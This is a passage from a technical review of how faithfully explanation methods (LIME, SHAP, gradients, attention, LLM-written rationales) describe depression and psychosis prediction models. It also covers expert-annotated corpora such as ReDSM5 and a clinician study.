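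*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) tested six faithfulness measures by checking whether each scored relatively faithful explanations above random ones. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best. But this is a weak test, and *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (2024) quotes the 2022 study's warning that such measures can "even lead to contradictory conclusions".

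### What deletion does to a text

Removing the symptom phrases from the example leaves "Diagnosed last year. I and I." Few people write like that, so the model's training data contained little similar text, and its 91% may partly be an effect of the broken sentences. Some researchers instead replace each removed word with a placeholder that was used in the language model's original training.

The scores depend on whether removed text is deleted or replaced with placeholders. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested both on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Switching from deletion to placeholders lowered the comprehensiveness of one SHAP variant from 0.664 to 0.598 and raised its sufficiency from 0.260 to 0.383. The change in comprehensiveness was about eleven times the difference between that variant and standard Kernel SHAP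 under deletion, which was only 0.006. LIME and the SHAP methods still beat random rankings under either rule.

Deletion tests on clinical data can also be too noisy to interpret. In *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a study of dementia detection from language, deleting the 5% of words that most favored dementia lowered one model's score by 0.008 ± 0.016 and another's by 0.026 ± 0.029. Deleting the words with the most influence in either direction often raised the dementia score, because many of them were evidence against dementia. A depression study would face the same problem with a phrase like "slept well".

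### Scores from different models

Suppose a symptom bottleneck gives a post a 60% probability of depression and an ordinary network gives it 95%. The bottleneck's comprehensiveness cannot exceed 0.60, however faithful its explanation is, while the ordinary network's could reach 0.95. Redundancy can also lower comprehensiveness. If a model draws on ten remarks about low mood, removing one will barely change its prediction, even if the explanation correctly ranks that remark first.

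*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applied SHAP to similarly accurate models of housing data and found that a deletion-based score ranged from 0.73 to 0.88 across the models. So if a symptom-based model with attention scored 0.1 higher than BERT with SHAP, the whole difference could come from the models rather than the explanation methods.

Researchers can avoid this problem by applying every explanation method to the same model. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that post-hoc methods also work on intrinsically interpretable models. With Nerella and Yarra's speech model, for example, researchers could rank the interview segments by sleep attention, by SHAP, by integrated gradients and at random. They could then remove the top segments from each ranking and compare how much the sleep score changes.

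### No fixed order among post-hoc methods

The result of such a test would depend much on which post-hoc methods were included. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) compared several of these methods on film reviews, tweets and pairs of sentences, using three types of network. They masked from 0% to 100% of each text's words in steps of 10%, starting with the words an explanation ranked highest, and measured how much the model's performance dropped. Gradient methods were the most faithful. LIME, Shapley sampling (which approximates Shapley values) and occlusion (which blanks out one word at a time) were considerably less faithful and took longer to compute. The study did not include integrated gradients or attention.

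The success of the gradient methods depended on how researchers reduced their output to one number per word. A network represents each word as a long vector, so these methods produce many numbers for each word. If two of those numbers are 3 and −3, their average is 0, but their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares, is 4.24. For BERT on sentence pairs, multiplying the gradient by the input scored 0.796 with the L2 norm and 0.364 with the average on a combined measure of faithfulness and four other properties. LIME scored 0.809.

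Post-hoc methods can disagree even about a simple model. Suppose a model gives a post a probability of 0.9 if it contains both "can't" and "sleep", and 0.1 otherwise. Deleting either word lowers the probability by 0.8, so occlusion gives each word a score of 0.8, and the two scores add up to twice the change from deleting both words. SHAP divides that change equally and gives each word 0.4. LIME also gives each word 0.4 if it weights all four versions of the text equally, but its linear formula then predicts 0.7 for the full post and −0.1 for the post without either word. A reader can't tell from any of these scores that the words matter only together.

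Later studies have not settled on an order:

- *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) examined how explanations respond to adversarial changes in the text. LIME and SHAP were among the best methods, and plain gradients responded least.
- In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024), SHAP did best in a test of whether explanations point to the relevant part of a text, and LIME did no better than random scores. But when the study removed fewer than ten words, LIME's choices lowered accuracy slightly faster than SHAP's.
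- *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) tested six methods on models that use clinical data over time. Integrated gradients was consistently at or near the top, while SHAP took much longer and offered little advantage.
- On a medical triage task in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, LIME had the best comprehensiveness and a SHAP variant had the best sufficiency, at −0.124. (A negative value means that the model was more confident with the highlighted words alone than with the full text.)

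Beating LIME in one test would therefore be weak evidence that symptom-aligned attention is better than post-hoc explanation in general.

### Making attention more faithful

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, tried to reduce the mixing of words that had complicated the earlier dispute over attention. They gave each word in the vocabulary an extra score $s$ that doesn't depend on its context, and changed the network's summary of a text to

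$$c=\sum_i \alpha_i\,s_{x_i}h_i$$

where $h_i$ is the vector for word $x_i$ in context and $\alpha_i$ is its attention weight. To rank the words, they multiplied each attention weight by its gradient. They then deleted words in order of rank until the model changed its answer. The fewer deletions this takes, the better the ranking.

They ran the test on 50 combinations of data set, encoder and type of attention. Their method beat deleting words one at a time, input times gradient, and integrated gradients in 40 of the 50. However, they applied those rivals to networks without the extra word scores, so the comparison changes the model along with the explanation. Averaging their published results over all data sets and encoders helps separate the two effects. The table shows the share of words that had to go before the answer changed:

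| Network | Ranking method | Additive attention | Dot-product attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | attention weight | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Original | attention × gradient | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Original | deleting one word at a time | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Original | input × gradient | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Original | integrated gradients | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| With word scores | attention × gradient | 0.17 | 0.21 |

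Chrysostomou and Aletras found that raw attention weights gave the worst ranking on the original networks. Multiplying the weights by their gradients made them slightly better than integrated gradients in networks with additive attention, but much worse in networks with dot-product attention. Changing the network produced the largest improvement, and usually improved the other methods too. A symptom-based architecture might likewise make a model easier to explain by any method, without giving its own attention an advantage over SHAP or gradients.

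### What the mental-health studies tested

Kerz and colleagues used MentalRoBERTa, a language model trained on Reddit posts about mental health, to detect ADHD, anxiety, bipolar disorder, depression and stress. They explained its predictions with LIME and with AGRAD, which gives word $i$ the importance

$$A_i=-\frac{\partial L}{\partial\alpha_i}\,\alpha_i$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss, a measure of its error. A positive AGRAD value means that more attention to the word would reduce the error. Kerz and colleagues call AGRAD self-explaining because it uses the model's own attention. But it also needs gradients, which the model does not use to make a prediction. AGRAD therefore has as much in common with integrated gradients as with a built-in explanation.

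For every test post, the researchers took the ten words that each method ranked most important and sorted them with LIWC, a dictionary of psychological word categories. In the depression model, 12.9% of AGRAD's words concerned cognitive processes, 5.5% social processes and 5.0% emotions. The table doesn't show how common these categories are in the posts. If 13% of all their words concerned cognitive processes, choosing words at random would give nearly the same percentage for that category.

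Kerz and colleagues put the LIME results in a supplement because AGRAD showed more pronounced differences between their models. A method that exaggerates differences would show them too. Deleting the ten words each method listed and rerunning the model would have shown which list the prediction depended on more, but they did not report such a test.

They also built models from more readable inputs, such as measures of writing style and emotional vocabulary. For depression, the best of these had an F1 of 62.9, compared with 70.1 for MentalRoBERTa. A recurrent network still combined the inputs, so the researchers needed LIME to estimate which ones mattered. *An Audio Language Model-Based Voice Concept Bottleneck Framework for Interpretable Health Assessment* (2026) does something similar with voice recordings. Its classifier receives 14 named voice features, each with five levels, and the framework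 uses SHAP as part of its own explanation, to show which features influenced the classifier. In correctly classified cases of depression, the two most important were reduced variation in pitch and slow speech.

#### Attention weighted by gradients

*Hierarchical attention interpretation* (2023) applies gradient-weighted attention to video blogs. Its model has several layers, each with several sets of attention weights. For each layer, the method multiplies the weights by their gradients, sets negative results to zero and averages the sets to get a map $\bar A$. It then updates a table of relevance scores:

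$$R\leftarrow R+\bar A R$$

At the start, each sentence is relevant only to itself. Each layer's update adds the relevance that attention carries over from other sentences. The final table therefore reflects mixing in earlier layers, which a heat map of the last layer's weights would not show.

The two-segment example from the discussion of attention shows why the gradients help. With the other weight held fixed, each segment's gradient is the amount that segment would add at full weight, 0.1 or 3.0. Multiplying these gradients by the attention weights, 0.8 and 0.2, gives the segments' actual contributions.

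On 69 test videos, the model had an F1 of 0.897, compared with 0.768 for a version that classified sentences separately and took a majority vote. The paper supports its explanations with one correctly classified video. The video's most relevant sentences include the phrase "depression has been kicking in", and the method highlights the word "depression". The paper reports no deletion test. If the highlight is faithful, the model relied on the speaker naming the disorder, which an explanation limited to the nine symptoms could not have shown.

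Better evidence for the technique comes from *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, which found it competitive in tests of comprehensiveness and sufficiency on attention-based models. None of those tests involved symptom-based screening for depression.

Deng, Luz and de la Fuente Garcia (2025), in *An interpretable speech foundation model for depression detection*, used a new interpretation method to identify acoustic features in long recordings. They report that reduced loudness and fundamental frequency (heard as lower pitch) were relevant to the model's predictions. This agrees with clinical findings, which makes the explanation plausible. To test whether it is also faithful to the model, researchers could raise a recording's loudness, leave the rest unchanged and see whether the depression score falls.

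#### Moments that viewers also notice

A master's thesis from Delft looks for important moments in a different way. Papadopoulou (2025), in *Salient moment detection for depression prediction*, divided recordings into 3.5-second segments and scored each one by how much the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's output changed from the previous segment. For a yes/no prediction with probability $p$, entropy is

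$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If the probability of depression rises from 0.5 to 0.9, entropy falls from 1 to 0.47. But if it jumps from 0.1 to 0.9, entropy is 0.47 both before and after. A score based only on the change in entropy would miss that a confident model had reversed its prediction.

Seventeen people without clinical training watched thirty 8.5-second clips, rated how depressed each speaker seemed and chose the most influential frame. They also described the facial and vocal cues they noticed. Their observations about the moments they chose matched those about the model's moments only when the model was right. Disagreement with viewers might therefore be a sign of a wrong prediction, but it wouldn't show that the explanation was unfaithful, since a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction may well point to something people consider irrelevant.

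For *PAT* (2026), evaluators read the posts of 100 depressed users from each of two data sets to check whether the symptom ranked highest by the model's attention appeared in them. It did in 90.0% of cases on one set but only 61.1% on the other, eRisk2018. Here too, a symptom that the posts don't support is a poor description of the user but may still be an accurate report of a score the model used.

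### Rationales written by language models

A language model can also explain a prediction in ordinary prose. *Depression Detection on Social Media with Large Language Models* (2024) uses one after a conventional classifier has judged whether a user is depressed. The language model is given the classification, the user's symptom-related posts and a summary of their moods, and is prompted to write an explanation. The symptom annotations and mood summary are also used in the system's prediction, so the explanation draws on relevant material. But the language model has no information about how the classifier weighed that material, and it might justify the opposite classification just as fluently. Deliberately giving it the wrong classification would test this.

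*Explainable Depression Symptom Detection in Social Media* (2023) tests two approaches, both based on the 21 BDI-II symptoms. In one, a model learns to produce the classification and explanation as a single output. In the other, a separate step explains an existing classification. Producing both together doesn't guarantee that the explanation is faithful. For example, if a model writes its label before its reasons, the written reasons cannot have influenced the label.

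Recent evaluations in this field mostly score rationales against human annotations. *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (2025) measures the "fidelity" of rationales to the passages that experts marked, not to the model's computation. It also checks whether a rationale names the right symptom and has a coherent structure.

A 2026 competition on suicide risk in Reddit posts scores explanations without measuring whether the risk prediction depended on them. According to *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA* (2026), F1 on the risk level makes up 40% of a team's score, and the other 60% is split equally between F1 on the supporting phrases and F1 on the contributing factors. A team could use one model to predict risk and an unrelated model to find phrases, and still get a perfect score.

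The entry by Hu and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Risk Prediction* uses a constraint to keep the evidence consistent with the predicted risk level. The entry scored 0.81 for risk and 0.76 for evidence. The constraint prevents confusing outputs such as a low risk level supported by a description of a suicide attempt, but it could also hide a real conflict between the two parts of the system, which an auditor would want to see.

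These scores are therefore not evidence that the rationales are faithful. When a rationale quotes the post, researchers can test this to some extent by measuring comprehensiveness, which is how much the classifier's prediction changes after they delete the quoted phrase. If the rationale paraphrases the post instead ("the user feels worthless"), they first have to find and change every passage that expresses the same idea.

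### Exact sums and approximate encoders

When a bottleneck model adds up eight PHQ-8 item scores, its last step can be explained without approximation. If the sleep score is 2, sleep added exactly 2 points to the total. SHAP would also be exact here, because a sum has no interactions between its parts, but it would measure from the average sleep score instead of zero. If that average were 0.8, SHAP would give sleep 1.2 points.

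It is harder to explain how the encoder turned an interview into a sleep score of 2. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* cautions that a model can be interpretable by design and still use a representation from an opaque component. In a depression model, the sleep score could reflect talk about low mood, or contain leakage. The sum would then show exactly how the model used the score, but the score would be mislabeled as a measure of sleep.

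Post-hoc methods can explain the whole process from words to prediction. They need no symptom labels and can reveal a shortcut, such as reliance on the word "diagnosed", that a list of symptoms leaves out. However, their explanations are approximate. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that LIME explains a simpler substitute for the model, so users also need to know how closely the substitute matches the original. In the example with "can't" and "sleep", the substitute was off by 0.2 for every version of the text.

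Critics also question whether to expect a good explanation from a model that wasn't designed to be explained. But some complaints about post-hoc methods are about the model itself. The survey *Explainable AI for Mental Disorder Detection via Social Media* (2024) objects that LIME and SHAP highlight only statistically important words when the model works from word statistics, but a faithful explanation of such a model should highlight only those words.

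Developers could combine the two approaches by applying integrated gradients to the path from the interview to the sleep score and using the exact sum for the path from the sleep score to the total. A clinician might learn that the remark "my husband has insomnia" raised the sleep score by about 1.5 points, and that sleep supplied 2 of the 10 points on the screen. The first number would be an estimate that depends on the chosen baseline, while the second would follow directly from the model's arithmetic.

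## Agreement with evidence marked by experts

Experts can mark the sentences in a post that show a symptom, and researchers can then count how many of those sentences a model also highlights. Unlike a deletion test, this comparison doesn't require rerunning the model. Its value depends on how the experts marked the sentences and on whether the model used the passages it highlighted to make its prediction.

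### The making of ReDSM5

Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2025), in *ReDSM5*, present 1,484 Reddit posts in which a licensed psychologist marked sentences that bear on the nine DSM-5 symptoms of depression. The posts come from an older corpus, *DepreSym* (2023), and the work had four stages:

1. Ten research teams in a competition ranked Reddit sentences by their relevance to each of the 21 BDI-II symptoms. The organizers pooled the top 50 sentences from each ranking.
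2. Three assessors judged whether the pooled sentences were relevant to the symptom. This produced 21,580 labeled sentences.
3. Bao and colleagues reconstructed the full posts behind these sentences and removed duplicates.
4. The psychologist read each post with the earlier BDI-II labels highlighted and a DSM-5 checklist alongside, discarded labels that seemed wrong, and marked sentences that supported or contradicted a DSM-5 symptom. Each decision has a short written clinical reason.

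A sentence such as "I sleep fine" can therefore have an explicit label for an absent symptom. Rizwan, Nabergoj and Demšar (2026), in *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users*, counted 2,058 annotations in the released file, of which 1,539 mark a symptom as present, 427 mark one as absent and 92 are special cases. The posts average 295 words, so the corpus probably has more than 20,000 sentences, and most are unmarked. The lack of a mark doesn't mean that a sentence denies a symptom. *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans* warns that models make the same mistake when they treat missing evidence as evidence that a symptom is absent.

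Depressed mood appears in 328 posts and worthlessness in 311, but changes in appetite in only 44 and psychomotor change in 35. Another 392 posts contain no DSM-5 symptom. (The paper's average of 1.39 symptoms per post seems to include the denials and special cases, because the nine symptom counts add up to only 0.87 per post.)

The baseline models had to name the symptoms in each post:

| Model | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
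|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (a simple word-based classifier) | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Convolutional network | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| BERT | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2, a small language model | 0.54 | 0.49 |

Micro-F1 pools all the decisions, while macro-F1 gives every symptom the same weight. Bao and colleagues published no scores for individual symptoms, but BERT's much lower macro-F1 suggests it did worse on rare symptoms.

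Rizwan and colleagues trained a classifier on ReDSM5 using only sentences that contain a symptom, and reached a macro-F1 of about 0.93 on the validation set they used to choose its settings. When they applied it to Twitter, it gave high scores to many tweets with no symptom in them. Even with two filters in front of it and stricter thresholds, only 48% to 59% of the tweets it flagged contained depressive-symptom language. Naming the symptom in a sentence known to contain one seems far easier than finding such a sentence.

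A model could also do well on ReDSM5 without using the sentences that experts marked. The most distinctive words in the symptom-free posts relate to games and fandom. First-person singular pronouns make up 52% of the personal pronouns in those posts, compared with 63% to 70% in posts with a symptom.

### Three other depression corpora

PRIMATE's labels apply to whole posts, so they can be used to test whether a model names the right PHQ-9 symptom but not whether it highlights the right sentence. Crowd workers labeled the posts, and mental health professionals then verified the labels. *Your Model Is Not Predicting Depression Well And That Is Why* (2024) had a mental health professional re-annotate the loss-of-interest labels and found that many of the original positives were false. PSAT's clearest gain in accuracy was on PRIMATE, so it may have learned some of the annotators' mistakes.

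BDI-Sen and PsySym both mark sentences. The table gives the positive examples that Bao, Pérez and Parapar took from them for an earlier study.

| Corpus | Symptoms | Posts | Marked sentences | Average post length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDI-Sen | 21, from the BDI-II | 357 | 546 | 127 tokens |
| PsySym | 14 for depression, from the DSM-5 | 752 | 764 | 515 tokens |

A typical PsySym post has one marked sentence of about 13 tokens (words or parts of words), which is less than 3% of its text. In BDI-Sen, the marks cover about 17% of the text, so a random highlight is far more likely to overlap with them.

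### How far annotators agree

Two annotators who mark sentences at random will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. ReDSM5 has no kappa, because a single psychologist made the final decisions. That psychologist also saw the earlier labels, so even a comparison with the first three assessors would not be independent.

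Experts can disagree even when they have much more information than a Reddit post. For *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), two psychiatrists read complete clinical notes and judged whether each held enough information for a diagnosis. Their agreement was 0.593 by kappa and 0.874 by another measure, Gwet's AC1. Such a gap can arise when one answer is very common. If both psychiatrists called 90% of notes sufficient, for example, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, and kappa discounts agreement expected by chance. When both found a note sufficient, they chose the same diagnostic code in 79.9% of cases and the same broad group of disorders in 89.5%.

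No laboratory test can settle these disagreements between psychologists. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) points out that judgments in mental health have to rest on self-report, observed behavior and expert consensus. A model whose evidence differs from what one psychologist marked may therefore match what another marked.

### Scoring a model's quotations

In *Explainable Depression Symptom Detection in Social Media*, Bao, Pérez and Parapar trained models to decide whether a post shows any depressive symptom and to quote the sentences that show it. Their single-step system, WT5, outputs its label first and then the quotations. In the two-step systems, a separate network, T5, picks the quotations.

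The researchers compared the quotations with the marked sentences using three metrics. ROUGE-L measures long sequences of words that appear in the same order in both, BLEU counts shared short sequences, and Token F1 measures the overlap between individual tokens. If the expert marked "I can't sleep at night" and the model quoted "can't sleep", and each word counts as one token, the quotation has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/5, so its Token F1 is 0.57.

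On BDI-Sen and PsySym combined, the results were:

| System | Classification F1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WT5, single step | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| T5 classifies, T5 quotes | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| BERT classifies, T5 quotes | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| MentalBERT classifies, T5 quotes | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| GPT-3.5, from 60 examples | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

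A program that always answered "no symptom" would score 0.83 on classification, because most of the test posts are controls.

The three two-step systems have almost identical quotation scores, although they use different networks to classify posts. The network that picks the quotations reads the post but has no access to the classifier's calculations. Its scores therefore measure how well it finds the passages that annotators mark, and would be about the same for any classifier that flagged the same posts, whatever that classifier relied on.

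A model could also classify posts accurately even when its quotations matched the experts' marks poorly. When WT5 was trained on BDI-Sen and tested on PsySym, it classified posts with an F1 of 0.87, but its Token F1 was only 0.10. Training on PsySym itself raised these scores to 0.98 and 0.47. Incomplete marking may partly explain the low overlap. A 515-token post can easily contain a second sentence about low mood that no annotator marked, and quoting that sentence doesn't count as a match.

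The classifiers may also have been able to use text length as a shortcut. The paper describes its controls as random "control sentences", and if these were single sentences, length alone could have separated many of them from the long PsySym posts.

Two psychologists and a speech therapist then judged 209 of WT5's explanations. They counted an explanation as relevant if it gave evidence of a depressive symptom in the post, and they found 73%, 53% and 77% relevant. All three accepted 86 explanations and rejected 25. Pairs of assessors agreed 69% of the time on average, which the researchers consider in line with similar work. But with so many "relevant" votes, they would agree about 56% of the time by chance. Kappa for the three raters is only about 0.29, even though they had trained together beforehand. The assessors were not asked whether the classifier had used the quoted text, and they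 had no way to find out.

The ReDSM5 study scored written reasons in a similar way. Gemma 3, a language model, wrote reasons in the psychologist's format, with an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the psychologist's own. Another language model gave them 0.62 out of 1 for accuracy, coverage and clarity. Like PSAT's Average Knowledge Capture, these scores measure resemblance to clinical writing. They do not show why BERT or Llama chose a label, because Bao and colleagues scored the reasons independently of the classification.

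### Perfect agreement without faithfulness

Suppose a post reads "I picked up my refill on Monday. I haven't slept properly in weeks. My sister visits on Sunday." An expert marks the second sentence as evidence of a sleep problem. The model has a highlighter, which learned from expert marks, and a separate classifier, which learned from self-reported diagnoses. The highlighter chooses exactly the expert's sentence, so its Token F1 is 1. Rerunning the classifier on altered versions of the post gives these probabilities of depression:

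| Text | Probability |
|---|---|
| Whole post | 0.94 |
| Without the sentence about sleep | 0.94 |
| Without the sentence about the refill | 0.12 |
| Only the sentence about sleep | 0.12 |
| Blank text | 0.12 |

Removing the highlighted sentence does not change the classifier's prediction, and giving the classifier only that sentence produces the same prediction as a blank page. The classifier relies instead on mentions of refills, because people who mention them often report a diagnosis. The highlight matches the expert's mark perfectly but is not at all faithful to how the classifier made its prediction. Training the highlighter on more expert marks would not make it more faithful, because the highlighter is not connected to the classifier.

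The same doubt applies to *Analyzing Symptom-based Depression Level Estimation* (2024), which reports a strong correlation between its model's behavior and the tendencies of medical experts who annotated the DAIC-WOZ interviews. The correlation is a reason to take the model's analysis of interviews seriously, but it could also arise if the passages that experts notice tend to occur near whatever the model relies on.

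### Predicting from the marked passage alone

Agreement becomes more informative if the classifier receives only the highlighted text. With post $x$, a selector $s$ and a classifier $f$, the prediction is

$$\hat y=f(s(x))$$

In the example, the classifier would now see only the sentence about sleep and return 0.12. To raise the probability, the model would have to learn that poor sleep is evidence of depression or select the sentence about the refill. If it selected the refill, its agreement with the expert would fall to 0, exposing the shortcut. High agreement now means the classifier had to base its prediction on text an expert accepts as evidence.

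*From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans* moves in this direction with a system that infers the BDI-II answers from a small subset of the first-person passages it extracts, chosen to limit repetition. Zhang, Gao and colleagues, in *Explainable Depression Detection in Clinical Interviews with Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, similarly retrieve evidence from interview transcripts, partly because explanations that a language model writes afterwards can contain invented details. As with EDA's symptom record, retrieval restricts the prediction to the selected evidence only if the final model can't also read the full transcript.

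Even a classifier that sees only "Since my diagnosis I can't sleep" can rely on "diagnosis", so shorter passages make a stricter test. The choice of passage can also reveal words outside it. A selector trained jointly with the classifier could pick the sentence about sleep when it sees "refill" and the sentence about the sister otherwise. The classifier can then learn to treat the sleep sentence as a code for "refill", and every highlight on a depressed user's post would match the expert's even though the prediction relied on that word. Training the selector separately on expert marks, without the depression labels, removes the incentive for such a code. Nguyen and colleagues used the same remedy when they froze their symptom classifiers.

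Even for an unrestricted model, agreement with the evidence experts marked helps check how well an explanation describes the person. In *PAT*, for example, posts supported the model's top-ranked symptom more often than its lower-ranked ones, so a clinician should be more cautious about the lower-ranked symptoms.

### Experts who edit a language model's labels

*Self-Evolving Human-Centered Framework for Explainable Depression Symptom Annotation* (Cao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to draft annotations, because expert marks are slow to produce. The model selects possible evidence from a person's text, compares it with each DSM-5-TR criterion, and combines the results into a label and a severity level. Experts then verify the draft. One memory stores examples and another stores reflections on the experts' feedback, so that later drafts can improve without retraining. The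 system also exports the evidence, the reasoning and a history of edits.

In a pilot study on expert-reviewed samples, Cao and colleagues report more consistent annotation, better explanations and less manual revision. They left the effect of repeated feedback, the framework's "self-evolving" part, to future work. They intend the framework for building data sets and do not propose it for diagnosis.

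Less revision could mean that the drafts were good or that the experts deferred to them. Rizwan and colleagues' study shows how hard it is to tell. Its first author labeled 150 tweets without seeing a language model's labels, then reviewed the 71 disagreements and sided with the model in 47. The model may have followed the written rules more closely. But if experts tend to accept its suggestions, a similar model will later score well on "expert agreement" partly because the expert labels include those suggestions. Cao and colleagues' edit histories would help auditors look for this, and asking some experts to mark the same texts without a draft would directly measure how much the drafts influence them.

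### Symptoms that posts rarely show

People rarely talk about psychomotor change, as Tang and colleagues noted for interviews, and ReDSM5 has only 35 examples of it. A 20% test set would therefore contain about seven such posts. Missing one more of them would lower recall by about 14 percentage points, so a published score for this symptom would be a poor measure of how well a model detects it.

Synthetic text could supply more examples. *SynSym* (2026) describes 18,254 generated examples for 14 symptom categories, and experts checked a sample of 300 expressions. But a model trained on such examples learns how a language model writes about symptoms, and experts who find an expression accurate can't confirm that patients would write it. For slowed movement, video or a clinician's observation would be better evidence than more text.

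Other symptoms appear in posts often enough, but the posts leave out details a clinician would ask about. "I haven't slept properly in weeks" could come from someone with depression, a new baby or a job with night shifts. An interviewer can ask how often it happens, whether it is a change and whether it interferes with work, but an annotator has only the post, which in ReDSM5 can be as short as two words. The psychiatrists in *Ask Before You Diagnose* could decide that a case needed more information, an option annotators don't have when they must give a yes/no symptom label. An expert's mark on a post is therefore best read as a judgment that the sentence suggests the symptom, and a model can match that judgment without the symptom being present.

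### Marked evidence for other disorders

PsySym labels DSM-5 symptoms for several disorders, including depression. *MATCHA* (2026) does the same for Chinese, with 13,723 Weibo posts, 38 symptoms and 12 kinds of life event. Its 21 annotators had backgrounds in fields such as psychology, medicine and linguistics, and their average kappa was 0.72 on posts with several annotators. For suicide risk, the Reddit competition that scores supporting phrases also provides text evidence for comparison.

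Clinical records cover more conditions but often in less detail. *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (2026) lists 816 clinical notes with four labels, covering depression, post-traumatic stress disorder, OCD and bipolar disorder. It also lists a restricted-access collection of 37,211 health records with 50 labels for severe mental illness. Researchers can use a label on a whole record to check a model's conclusion, but not the sentences it chose as evidence. ReDSM5 has sentence labels with written reasons, but only for depression. Results from it may not hold for psychosis or mania, where people may not recognize or describe their own symptoms.

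## Studies with clinicians

The experts who annotated ReDSM5 read posts but not a model's explanations. When clinicians also see the explanations, researchers can measure preference, understanding, error detection and decision quality. Suppose a model gives a woman a sleep score of 2 because she mentioned her husband's insomnia. Researchers can test whether a psychiatrist likes the chart that displays the score, can identify the remark that raised it, notices that the remark concerns the husband, and makes a good decision about whether the woman needs further assessment. Preference is the easiest of these to measure, but a clinician who likes the chart may still not notice that the score is based on the husband's insomnia.

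### What clinicians preferred in CHiRPE

Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHiRPE*, developed new explanation formats with clinicians and asked 28 clinical experts to rate them. Their model concerns psychosis, not depression. It sorts young people into healthy controls and those at clinical high risk, a phase that often precedes a psychotic disorder. The data were 943 interview transcripts (the abstract gives 944) from 581 people aged 12 to 30 at 24 clinics. The system works in five steps:

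1. A program compares the interviewer's words with the standard questions of PSYCHS, an interview for detecting psychosis risk. It uses the matches to divide the transcript into 15 symptom domains, such as suspiciousness and ideas of guilt.
2. A small language model, Mistral-7B, summarizes each domain in the third person and then revises the summary to add anything it missed.
3. BERT classifies each summary as "high risk" or "healthy". A majority vote across the summaries decides the label for the whole transcript.
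4. SHAP gives each word in the summaries a value, and the program averages these values by sentence and by symptom domain.
5. Another language model, Qwen3-4B, writes a short narrative about an influential domain and adds a quotation from the participant.

Accuracy was above 90% with each of three versions of BERT. Trained research assistants supplied the labels, and PSYCHS is itself a test for this risk state, so the model mostly reproduces a human rating of the interview and doesn't predict who will develop psychosis.

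Fong and colleagues credit most of the accuracy to the division into symptom domains, which raised BERT's accuracy from 84% to 92%. Adding the summaries brought it to 91%. But the published percentages imply that the test sets differed. They fit 126 high-risk and 48 control transcripts for the undivided versions, and 140 and 31 for the divided ones. Always answering "high risk" would be right 72% of the time on the first set and 82% on the second, so part of the gain comes from the mix of cases. Some of the gain is probably real, because ClinicalBERT recognized 40% of controls without the division and the summaries, and 81% with both.

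The experts rated seven formats for interpretability from 1 to 5. Five raters also judged, from 1 to 7, how well each format matched the way they understand symptoms and how clinically intuitive it was:

| Format | Interpretability (28 experts) | Match with own reasoning (5 raters) | Clinically intuitive (5 raters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart of words | 2.18 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Highlighted words | 2.50 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
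| Bar chart of symptom domains | 3.71 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Most influential sentences | 4.25 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| One narrative | 4.08 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Symptom chart and one narrative | 4.32 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Several narratives | 4.21 | 6.0 | 5.6 |

The experts clearly preferred sentences and narratives to the usual SHAP displays. The four formats that contain sentences or narratives did not differ significantly from one another, so the combined format's top score is weak evidence that it is better than the other three. The experts also read in the questionnaire that the system was more than 90% accurate and that this was "very exciting". This may have raised the ratings overall, but it doesn't easily explain why some formats scored so much higher than others.

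All seven formats start from the same SHAP values for an ordinary BERT classifier. The division into domains affects BERT's input, but the network contains no symptom scores and no attention tied to symptoms. Developers can therefore explain predictions to clinicians in clinical terms without building an intrinsically interpretable model, and the experts' preference for such terms is not a reason to build a symptom bottleneck.

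The popular formats may also be less faithful than the unpopular ones. SHAP explains how BERT classified single summaries, but the final label comes from a vote. If BERT narrowly classifies eight of 15 summaries as "high risk" and strongly classifies the other seven as "healthy", the label is "high risk" even though the longest bars in the symptom chart point toward "healthy". Qwen3-4B writes the narrative from the interview material without access to BERT's calculations. An automatic check found that 6.76% of the narratives' statements contradicted their source. The experts could not have detected either problem from a sample explanation.

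The study also didn't test the experts' understanding. They reported how interpretable a format seemed, but they didn't have to predict the model's answer for a new transcript or say what change to the transcript would reverse that answer. One respondent wasn't sure whether the model had read the full transcript or only a summary, which matters a good deal for interpreting the highlighted words.

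### Psychologists thinking aloud

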